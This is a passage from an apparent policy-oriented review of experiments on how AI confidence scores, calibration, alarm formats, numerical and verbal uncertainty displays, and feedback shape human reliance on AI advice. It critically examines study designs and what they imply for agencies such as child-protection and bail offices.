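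People may also fail to act on a score that changes during a task. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had participants look for potholes with a drone that could inspect the road automatically. In bad weather, the reliability indicator dropped sharply, and participants would have done better to inspect the road themselves. Those who received no prompt beyond the indicator kept relying on the drone about as much as before.

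### Labels that point the right way or the wrong way

Fregosi and her co-authors studied what happens when the confidence display is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI system's recommendation, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the system to be right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

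The researchers called eight of the 20 recommendations "calibrated" because they were right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They called seven "miscalibrated" because they were wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five had medium confidence.

| | "Calibrated" items | "Miscalibrated" items |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points (95% interval 18 to 23) | 2 points (0 to 4) |
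| Accepting wrong advice (odds ratio) | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.21) | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.62) |
| Rejecting right advice (odds ratio) | 0.54 (0.45 to 0.66) | 6.29 (4.98 to 7.95) |

The first odds ratio covers people who began with the right answer and then saw wrong advice. It compares switching to the wrong answer with keeping the right one. Fregosi and colleagues call this ratio automation bias, although it doesn't establish that people ignored evidence available to them. The second covers people who began with a wrong answer and then saw right advice, and compares rejecting the advice with accepting it. In both cases, a value above 1 means that the harmful response was more common.

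The 6.29 is the odds of one pattern divided by the odds of the other, so it does not mean that people rejected right advice six times as often as they accepted it. If about three quarters of the first answers were wrong, as in the pilot, people would have rejected right advice a little over three times as often as they accepted it. That is still a lot, given that the system was right about twice as often as they were.

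The word "calibrated" is also misleading here. Calibration is a property of a whole set of recommendations, so even a perfectly calibrated system makes some confident errors. Under this experiment's definition, each of those errors would count as miscalibrated. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) simulated a calibrated assistant in the more usual way. For each problem, the researchers drew a confidence level between 50% and 95% at random, then made the answer correct with that probability.

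Fregosi and colleagues varied something closer to discriminating power than to calibration. In the eight "calibrated" items, high-confidence recommendations were always right and low-confidence ones always wrong, and in the seven "miscalibrated" items this was reversed. Few real systems have confidence labels that are always right or always backward. Each participant saw a mix of both kinds of item, so the labels pointed the right way in only eight of 15 cases, and someone who understood this would have ignored them.

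The difference between 20 points and 2 also can't be attributed to the labels alone, because people gain mainly from right advice and Fregosi and colleagues do not report how often the system was right within each group. In a hypothetical split that fits the published totals, six of the eight "calibrated" recommendations and only two of the seven "miscalibrated" ones were right. If right advice raised accuracy on a puzzle by 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by 5, this split would produce average gains of 21 and 5 points even if the labels had no effect.

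The figures for rejecting correct advice are better evidence that the labels mattered, since they cover only cases where the system was right. But every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, and the puzzles with low-confidence advice may have differed in other ways. The first three recommendations were all correct and none was "miscalibrated", so the "calibrated" items may have benefited from coming early. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the problem of fixed items and order, and suggest randomising the order in future. Randomly assigning labels to puzzles would separate the effect of the label from that of the puzzle.

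Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice, with averages of 2.48 and 1.87 on a four-point scale. Whether the label was correct made much less difference (2.21 versus 2.09). If an agency surveys its staff about how useful a tool is, their ratings may therefore mostly reflect how confident the tool sounds.

### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested calibration in the ordinary sense. Participants said whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the system's answer and percentage confidence, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Individual scores stayed within 15 points of the average.

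The first experiment had 126 participants, who did ten practice tasks and then 30 more without learning the correct answers. The second had another 126 and differed only in the practice stage, when participants were told whether their system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also saw the correct answer after each practice task and the system's overall accuracy at the end.

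| System's average confidence | Advice adopted, no information about calibration | Gain in accuracy | Advice adopted, informed about calibration | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

In the first experiment, people followed the stated confidence. They adopted more advice from the overconfident system, including more of its wrong advice, and less from the underconfident one, including less of its right advice. Both groups gained significantly less accuracy than the group with the well-calibrated system. Only 26% of those with the overconfident system recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident system recognised that it was underconfident.

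The poorly calibrated systems still helped. People without AI were right about 65% of the time on these photographs, so a gain of 7 points would bring them to about 72%, slightly above the system's own 70%. The well-calibrated system would have brought them to about 77%, a clear case of complementary performance. By this estimate, a ten-point error in the average score removed most of the gain over the system working alone.

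In the second experiment, about three quarters of the participants with a poorly calibrated system recognised the problem. They responded by trusting the system less in general, although in principle they could have corrected its scores by subtracting about ten points if it was overconfident or adding ten if it was underconfident. People with the overconfident system adopted 46% of its advice, down from 70% in the first experiment. They accepted wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, and their accuracy gain did not change significantly.

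Participants knew that the underconfident system was right more often than its scores implied, which is a reason to follow it more, but their adoption rate hardly rose. They also rated its predictions as less trustworthy than people in the first experiment had, although its accuracy was the same. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge a system as they would a coworker, and read overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

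The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was a system that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Its example of underconfidence overstated the gap by the same amount. The second experiment also combined the warning with feedback on accuracy, so we can't tell which changed people's behaviour. A warning that gave the size of the error, or a display that had already corrected it, might have worked better. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tests whether people can learn to make this correction themselves when they get feedback after every judgment.

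An agency that finds its tool is overconfident should therefore recalibrate the scores if it can. If it only warns its staff, it may replace one kind of error with another.

Nizri and colleagues found little sign that recalibration changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of the chance of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, both before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Different groups saw different versions of the same neural network's predictions. Recalibration cut the average gap between stated and actual frequency from 8.9 points to 0.8 for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. It did not noticeably change people's trust in the model or how closely their ratings tracked its predictions.

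This result seems to conflict with the photograph experiment because the two studies measured different things. Nizri and colleagues used the correlation between predictions and actions, which shows whether people acted more strongly on higher predictions. A correlation doesn't change if every score rises by ten points and everyone becomes more willing to act by the same amount. It would therefore miss much of the effect Li and colleagues found, because the inflated scores mainly raised the overall rate at which people followed the system.

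Nizri and colleagues did manage to raise the correlation by making the scores more extreme. They relied on prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, according to which people treat low probabilities as higher than they are and high ones as lower. Its standard formula for how a stated probability *p* feels is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ sets the strength of the distortion. With the researchers' value of 0.71, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. They therefore displayed high probabilities as higher and low ones as lower, to make the perceived figure match the real one. People's actions then tracked the predictions more closely than with the plain calibrated scores in both experiments.

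This measure does not show whether closer tracking leads to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), whose work both Nizri and colleagues and Fregosi and colleagues discuss, found that people's final answers could become more accurate when a system appeared more confident than it was. This makes sense if people give the system too little weight, because the inflated score then offsets part of their error. But the benefit depends on people continuing to make that error and not learning that the score is inflated. When people in the photograph experiment learned that their system was overconfident, they followed it far less. A public agency would also find it hard to defend showing a judge a score of 97% when its own records support 90%.

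### What the pooled experiments show

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest synthesis of this kind of research. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

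Which comparison matters depends on whether an agency can let the system decide alone. If it can, the negative figure is a reason to consider doing so, at least where only average accuracy matters. If the law requires a judge to decide, the alternative is a judge without the system, so the positive figure is more informative. That figure may be somewhat too high, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in favour of experiments in which AI improved on people alone. They also point out that average accuracy can hide rare but very serious errors, as in bail decisions. People who catch a few of those errors may be worth having even if they lower average accuracy.

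The results differed greatly between experiments, and whether people or the AI were better at the task explained part of the difference. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and co-authors, who used an AI that was right 73% of the time in two tasks. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, which fits the explanation for Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's result.

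Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers put less emphasis on it. That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The analysis compares experiments that displayed confidence with others that did not, and these also differed in their tasks, systems and participants. It also pools good scores with bad ones, which could hide real effects. Li and Steyvers found, in an experiment with coloured dots, that the value of a score depends heavily on its quality. The result is still evidence against the idea that displaying a confidence score will improve decisions whatever the score and the task.

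Later reviews have not settled the matter. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026) found only three papers that varied how the system expressed its confidence. These papers averaged 151 participants, and all three used simulated systems.

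## Experiments on people's own confidence and on learning from feedback

To know when to follow a system, people have to judge both its chances of being right and their own. A caseworker who is right 60% of the time in some kind of case but feels 90% sure will reject advice with an accurate confidence score of 80%. A better score would not help, because the caseworker's mistake is about their own accuracy. People's confidence in themselves and the way they interpret a system's scores can also change as they work with it.

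### Misjudging one's own answers

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, ran three experiments in which people guessed from facts such as age, education and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first, 94 people answered, rated their confidence, saw the prediction of a well-calibrated AI that was right 75% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Their final answers were wrong more often when their confidence in their first answer had been misplaced, meaning high for a wrong answer or low for a right one. People with poorly calibrated confidence also made more errors, whether the AI was right or wrong. This may partly reflect skill, since someone who is bad at the task will make more errors whatever the AI advises.

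The second experiment tested three ways to improve people's confidence ratings, with 241 people and no AI. One group had to say what might make their answer wrong before rating their confidence. Another group bet up to ten coins on each answer. A third group first did 20 extra cases, saw the right answers, and received a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. The first and third methods improved calibration, while betting had no significant effect. The control group had the worst calibration, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the first and third groups did. An agency therefore can't rely on its staff's own assessment of whether their confidence is appropriate.

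In the third experiment, 57 people had the feedback session before working with the AI and 60 did not. When they disagreed with the AI, those who had the session more often chose whichever answer, their own or the AI's, had the higher confidence. They rejected right advice less often than the other group but accepted wrong advice about as often. Their final answers were more accurate than the other group's and than the AI's, which were right 75% of the time. But their first answers were already right 78% of the time, and the AI did not significantly improve on that. They had also seen 20 more cases with the correct answers, so they may just have become better at guessing incomes.

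Feedback improved people's confidence ratings, but those who received it made more errors than those who did not when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. This happened because siding with the more confident party leads to the wrong answer in such cases. Ma and colleagues argue that the benefits should outweigh these errors if the AI is well calibrated, since its confidence will then favor the correct answer more often than not.

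### Self-confidence that drifts towards the system's

Siding with whichever of the person or the AI is more confident works only if the person's confidence stays separate from the AI's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether it does, using the same kind of income question. Their 270 participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80%. People working alone were right 64% of the time.

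Participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it. The effect persisted after they stopped, but was weaker. Some people became more confident and others less. Whether the AI advised them, had an equal say or made the decisions while they watched made no clear difference. The lasting effect resembles a finding in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, where people kept making an AI's errors after they stopped using it.

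Moving towards 80% made most people's confidence less accurate. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so any further rise in their confidence took it further from their real accuracy. For someone more confident than the AI, moving towards 80% would be an improvement.

When a person's confidence drifts toward the system's, it becomes harder to tell which of them should decide. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time in every kind of case and reports 80% confidence. A caseworker is right 90% of the time in half of the cases and 60% in the other half, and knows which half is which. They get 85% right by keeping their own answer in the first half and following the system in the second. If their confidence drifts to 80% in every case, they can no longer tell the halves apart, and their best option is to follow the system every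 time, which gets 80% right.

The experiment gives only indirect evidence of such flattening, because Li and colleagues mainly measured each person's average confidence. More accurate people were slightly more confident before they worked with the AI (a correlation of 0.17), but this link nearly disappeared during and after that work (0.06 and 0.03). The link was weak to begin with, and it is based on differences between people rather than between one person's easy and hard cases. Every group worked with the AI, so practice or differences between the three sets of questions could also explain some of the decline.

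Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right. Their confidence drifted less toward the AI's, and by the final stage it was not significantly closer than at the start. People who can see their own results seem to depend less on the AI's confidence when judging how confident to be.

### Human alignment

A person's confidence and an AI system's confidence can each be informative and still be hard to use together. People normally assume that an event becomes more likely as either the system's estimate or their own suspicion rises. A decision rule that fits this assumption never switches from acting to not acting because one of the two has gone up. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that in some situations every such rule falls short of the best possible one, even though the system's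 score is perfectly calibrated.

Here is an invented example with 400 families, 100 in each cell. Each figure is the share of families in which a child comes to harm.

| | System estimates 40% | System estimates 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker is not worried | 10% | 80% |
| Caseworker is worried | 70% | 40% |

The columns average 40% and 60%, so the system is calibrated. The caseworker's worry is also informative, since harm occurs in 55% of the families they worry about and 45% of the others. But among the families they worry about, harm is less likely when the score is higher. This could happen if the caseworker and the system both react to the same old allegation, which the family dealt with long ago.

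If the office wants to act whenever harm is more likely than not, it should act only in the cells where harm is 70% or 80% likely, which gives the right decision for 75% of families. No sensible rule does this, because the office would have to act on a worried caseworker's case when the score is 40% but not when it is 60%. The best sensible rule is to act if either the caseworker is worried or the score is 60%, which gives the right decision for 70% of families.

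*Human alignment* is the condition that rules out such reversals. If *h* is the person's confidence that the event will happen and *b* is the system's, then

P(event | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(event | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′

The event must never become less likely when the person, the system or both are more confident of it. Despite the name, the person and the system don't have to agree. If the condition holds, some sensible rule does as well as any possible rule. If it fails by at most α, the best sensible rule falls short of the best possible rule by at most 2.5α, when each right decision counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0.

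Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also show how to repair a score that isn't aligned by recalibrating it separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, a worried caseworker would see 70% where the system now displays 40%, and 40% where it displays 60%. The agency would need caseworkers to record their own view before they see the score, and it would need enough past cases at each confidence level to recalculate the score. Because the new score would already include the caseworker's view, a caseworker who adjusted it again for the same worry would count that worry twice.

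The same researchers later tested the idea with a card game in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025). In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and stated their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's estimate and could change their guess. Three groups of about 100 people had the same calibrated AI, but the researchers varied alignment by choosing which 21 cards to show. In the least aligned group, they tilted the visible cards towards the AI's estimate. For example, if the pile was redder than the AI estimated, players tended to see too few red cards.

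Players in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely than players in the least aligned group to switch to the best guess for a pile when they had not chosen it first. They were one or two percentage points less likely to keep a first guess that was already the best.

The 15-point difference is probably larger than the effect of alignment itself. Biasing the cards towards the AI's estimate also led players and the AI to make the same mistake more often, which left the AI fewer chances to correct them. The theorem cannot explain the difference either, because it concerns the best result that a sensible rule can reach, which was nearly the same in every group. A fourth group gives a cleaner test. Its players saw cards selected in the same way as those for the least aligned group, but got a realigned score, which the researchers had computed from the games of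 302 other people. Realignment improved final guesses by only about two points, whether or not the first guess had been the best one, and the evidence was weak for players who had started with a poor guess.

Alignment may also make a score easier to learn. Suppose an official has four levels of confidence and the system has ten. If nothing is assumed about how the two fit together, the official has to learn from experience what to do in each of 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence, and should act whenever the system's score is above the relevant one. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* shows how this affects the total loss during learning. Over *T* decisions, the loss can grow in proportion to √(40*T*) in the worst case without alignment, but no faster than about √(4*T* log *T*)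 with it. In tests on data from the card game and four other tasks, learning algorithms that looked for cut-offs did better than one that treated every combination separately, except on a task about incomes, where the outcome did not rise steadily with the AI's score. These tests show what algorithms can learn from the data, and people may learn more slowly or differently.

### Learning what a score means

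In the photograph experiment, people warned about a miscalibrated system mostly trusted it less and did not correct its scores. *Learning to Trust*, by Li and Steyvers, shows that people can learn to correct the scores if they see the result after every judgment. In each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour an AI had picked as the most common and how confident it was, judged whether it was right, and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by working out what the AI's confidence meant.

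The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four kinds of score. The typical scores in the table are the centres of the researchers' distributions, converted from log-odds to percentages.

| Kind of score | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
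| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with scores that were too high or too low as with the standard ones. The reversed score, where high confidence meant a likely error, was much harder to use. With it, 44% of participants got at most 60% of the last 20 trials right, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

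Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two quantities. If the AI states a confidence of *c*, the participant believes that it is right with probability *v*, where

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*))

The first quantity, *b*, is *baseline trust*, which raises or lowers belief in the AI at every score. The second, *w*, is *sensitivity* to the score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 believes the AI exactly as much as the score indicates, someone with *w* = 0 ignores the score, and someone with a negative *w* believes the AI less as the score rises.

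After each trial, the participant subtracts *v* from the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, to get the difference δ. Baseline trust changes by δ times a learning rate. Sensitivity changes by δ times a second learning rate times the log-odds of the AI's stated confidence, so an error at 90% confidence lowers sensitivity more than an error at 60%.

The average participant started with a trust of *b* = 0.60 and a sensitivity of *w* = 0.69, so they treated a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 80% as 83%. If the AI then turned out to be wrong, at the learning rates Li and Steyvers estimated for the overconfident group, trust would fall to 0.22 but sensitivity only to 0.63, and participants would treat the next 80% as 75%. People who saw the overconfident score lowered their trust faster after errors than they raised it after correct answers, and people who saw the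 underconfident score did the opposite, so each group learned most from the outcomes that revealed its system's bias.

Baseline trust (*b*) ended at −1.9 for the overconfident score and 2.5 for the underconfident one, and sensitivity (*w*) rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 for all but the reversed score. Participants would accept the AI's answer when *v* exceeds 50%, that is, when the log-odds of the score exceed −*b*/*w*. These averages imply cut-offs of roughly 66% for the overconfident score and 29% for the underconfident one. The best cut-offs were about 75% and 25%, so people had made most of the needed correction.

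With the reversed score, people who learned ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, so they had come to treat high confidence as a bad sign. Those who did not learn ended at almost exactly zero. They had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not realised it was a bad one.

A score can run backwards for one group of cases, as it did for the families that worried the caseworker in the invented example, even though an agency is unlikely to buy a score that runs backwards in every case. Staff would then have to learn the reversal for that group alone. Many people could not learn it when it applied to every case, so it is probably safer to fix the score than to expect staff to find the pattern.

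The task was also much easier than official work. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.998 by the bell-curve formula, so participants could learn a lot from each trial. When confidence separates them less well, a confident error may just be bad luck. Participants also had no evidence of their own to weigh against the score, so the experiment shows that people can learn to read a score, but not that they can learn when to prefer it to their own judgment.

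### When feedback comes late or never

Officials rarely get feedback of this kind. Douglas County's tool makes predictions two years ahead, so a screener who handles ten referrals a week would see about 1,000 before the first one's two years were up. By then, the screener may have left the job, and the county may have changed the tool.

Other outcomes, such as whether a detained defendant would have come to court, are never observed, and the decision affects which ones are missing. If a screener turns a referral away, the agency hears about later harm only if someone reports it. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* assumes that people see the outcome whatever they decide. Its discussion of limits gives loans as an exception, since a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

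The missing outcomes may be the ones that people most need. Participants with the overconfident score learned mainly from confident errors. If a bail tool overstates the risk of its highest-scoring defendants and judges detain nearly all of them, the confident errors are defendants who are in jail but would have come to court. The judges see nothing that would lower their trust in high scores, however many cases they hear. In child protection, the hidden errors are more likely to be among low scores, because screeners turn those referrals away. A year without reported harm after many rejected referrals could mean that the low scores were right or that nobody reported the harm.

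Decisions can also affect the outcomes that officials do see. If a high score leads to an investigation, and the investigation leads to a removal that would not otherwise have happened, the removal will look like proof that the score was right. Such feedback could make an official more confident in a poor score.

### Deliberately exaggerated scores

If people don't read scores correctly, a designer could change the scores to suit them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue for this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using four tasks. Participants had to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a comment, and whether a person had a high income. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

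The researchers first collected data on how people responded to this advice, and found that people adjusted their answers only about half the time. They then trained a model to predict whether someone would respond and by how much, and used it to search for the display that would make final answers most accurate. The display replaces *A*, the log-odds of the advice, with sign(*A*) × (α|*A*| + β), which changes the confidence shown but not the recommended answer. The factor α stretches the confidence, and β sets a minimum for it. With β = 1, for example, the displayed confidence is never below 73%.

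New participants then saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. In the United States, exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all tasks. The researchers repeated two of the tasks in Britain, where exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when they combined the data from the two countries.

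Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite this finding as a puzzle that motivated their theory, but human alignment can't explain it. Stretching the scores keeps every case in the same order, so it doesn't change whether the scores are aligned. The exaggeration probably offset people's tendency to underweight advice that was much better than their own answers. The advice was right 90% of the time for paintings and 87% for cities, while people alone were right 64% and 71% of the time. The gains were smaller for sarcasm and incomes, where the advice was right 78% of the time.

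The same exaggeration could therefore do harm where officials are as good as the system or already follow it too much. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, or tasks in which people were better than the AI. They acknowledge that the method can mislead users and isn't currently suitable for practical use.

They also treated people's behaviour as fixed, whereas Li and Steyvers's participants learned to discount an overconfident score within 50 trials. Another risk is that a system that displays 95% instead of 85% may also raise people's confidence in their own answers, making them less willing to follow it. Officials who rarely see outcomes might never learn that the scores are inflated. The exaggeration could then keep working for years, but the officials would also have no way to notice if it was making decisions worse.

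## Experiments comparing numbers, words, ranges and explanations

An agency can present the same estimate as a percentage, a coloured band, a phrase or a list of possible answers, with or without an explanation. The format clearly affects how often people follow a system. It is harder to show that one format helps them spot its mistakes, because formats usually differ in both appearance and how much information they give.

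### Graded alarms

Engineers who design alarms for aircraft and factories have studied how to convey probability to operators since the 1980s. An on-off alarm reduces a probability to a yes or a no. Designers often set it to go off at a low probability because missing a real fault could be disastrous. Many of the alarms are then false, and operators start to ignore them. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm display, which sorts alerts into levels, such as yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one.

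*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared an on-off alarm with two graded ones. In the experiment, 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which 30% of the containers were faulty. They had to decide from the alert alone whether to repair each container, while also working on a second task. All three alarms were equally good at detecting faults, and each raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. Participants knew how often each kind of alert was right.

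| Alarm | Alert | Share with a real fault | Number of alerts | Average number repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Two alert levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Three alert levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Participants lost as many points for a needless repair as for a missed fault, so they should have repaired a container only if the chance of a fault was above 50%. With the on-off alarm, the best policy was therefore to ignore every alert, but participants made repairs after 38 of the 68 alerts, with no information about which ones were more likely to be correct. The rates in the table imply about 35 wrong decisions on alerts with the on-off alarm, 22 with two levels and 18 with three. The best policy would have led to 29, 17 and 17.

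The amber level couldn't lower the minimum number of errors, because a container with an amber alert was as likely to be faulty as fine. It still helped in practice. With only yellow and red alerts, participants repaired nearly a quarter of the containers with a yellow alert, most of which were fine. With amber added, they repaired only one of the 34 with a yellow alert.

Both graded alarms reduced needless repairs but did not significantly reduce missed faults, which are usually the more dangerous error. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that participants with three alert levels may have acted on red and amber but treated yellow like green. If so, an on-off alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. Similarly, a child-protection screener who only checks whether a score is above the cut-off gains little from a scale of 1 to 20.

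In an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey with the same simulated plant, participants responded to about 70% of on-off alarms. With a graded alarm, they responded to 99% of red alerts and 31% of yellow ones, or 47% overall. They ignored more alerts with the graded alarm, but mostly ones that were likely to be false.

### Percentages, frequencies and colours

A percentage is only useful if people know what it is a percentage of. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of the scanner's alarms are real. An officer who reads "95%" as the chance that an alarm is right will trust the alarm far too much.

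Frequencies make this calculation easier to follow. Of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat, and the scanner flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags, so 95 of its 590 alarms are real. In a 2017 meta-analysis of problems like this one, McDowell and Jacobs found that about 24% of people solved them when given frequencies and about 4% when given probabilities. Even with frequencies, most people got the answer wrong, so it is safer to do the calculation for them.

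Du and colleagues had 60 people steer simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' photos, with help from an automated detector. Some participants knew how often the detector was right when it raised an alert and when it stayed silent. Others knew its overall success rate. Still others knew what share of threats and what share of harmless scenes it identified correctly. This last group relied on the detector less appropriately than the others and scored lower. An agency that tells investigators a tool "catches 95% of fraud" is giving them the same unhelpful kind of figure.

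Even when a percentage accurately gives the chance that a recommendation is right, people who understand it may disagree about whether 75% is high or medium, because they compare it with different things. A caseworker who is right 60% of the time has good reason to follow a system at 75%, while one who is right 90% of the time does not. The figure is also further above chance when there are ten possible answers than when there are two. A 75% risk that a defendant will miss court is high enough for a judge who detains people above 70%, but too low for one whose threshold is 80%.

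With coloured bands, the designer decides in advance how each confidence level is classified by choosing where the bands begin and end. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which green started at 76%, so 75% was yellow.

In one experiment, 201 people identified plants and animals in photographs with the help of an AI system's ranked list of labels. Participants who saw only the ranking were right 52% of the time. Those who also saw a percentage and a coloured bar for each label were right 57% of the time, and they were not significantly more confident. Always choosing the top label would have been right 59% of the time, so the participants may have improved by following the ranking more often, without getting better at spotting its errors.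 The numbers and colours appeared together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

Few experiments change only the format. Du and colleagues describe one by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, in which people used an imperfect aid to tell friendly soldiers from hostile ones. People relied on the aid more appropriately when its identification and its reliability were shown in the same display rather than separately. A random mesh pattern also worked better than a pie chart. Markus and colleagues report that people tend to prefer numbers to symbols and believe they can interpret the numbers, but that it isn't yet clear which format leads to better decisions.

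Some confidence figures look like probabilities but measure something else. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants saw the verdict "false" with 31% certainty for a claim about windmills. Someone who read this as a probability would conclude that the claim was 69% likely to be true. But the researchers had calculated certainty from entropy, which measures how evenly a model divides its probability between the possible answers. If they used the common conversion, one minus the entropy in bits, then 31% certainty corresponds to a probability of about 82% for the model's verdict.

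### Doubt in words

Language models can express doubt in ordinary sentences. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how such phrases affected 404 people answering eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For two groups, the researchers added doubt to a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

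| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI with no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, it significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects, which were not significant. People with no AI did best. They used their own internet searches for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw the AI express no doubt.

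The researchers added hedges at random, so the hedges could not help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. People did better because they followed the AI less often, and it was right only half of the time. The hedges also seem to have affected how people treated answers without one. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw a hedge were right 33% of the time. People in the first-person group were right 52% of the time when the answer was hedged and 44% when it was not.

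In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, these effects would cancel out when the system was right about 74% of the time. Random hedging would lower people's accuracy if the system were right more often than that.

Impersonal doubt cut agreement from 84.7% on answers without a hedge to 70.9% on answers with one. The drop for first-person doubt, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant. Impersonal wording might be at least as useful as first-person wording if hedges appeared mainly on answers that were likely to be wrong, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

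In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared the models' internal confidence, which readers could not see, with people's confidence in the models' answers. When people read the models' default explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than was possible using the internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

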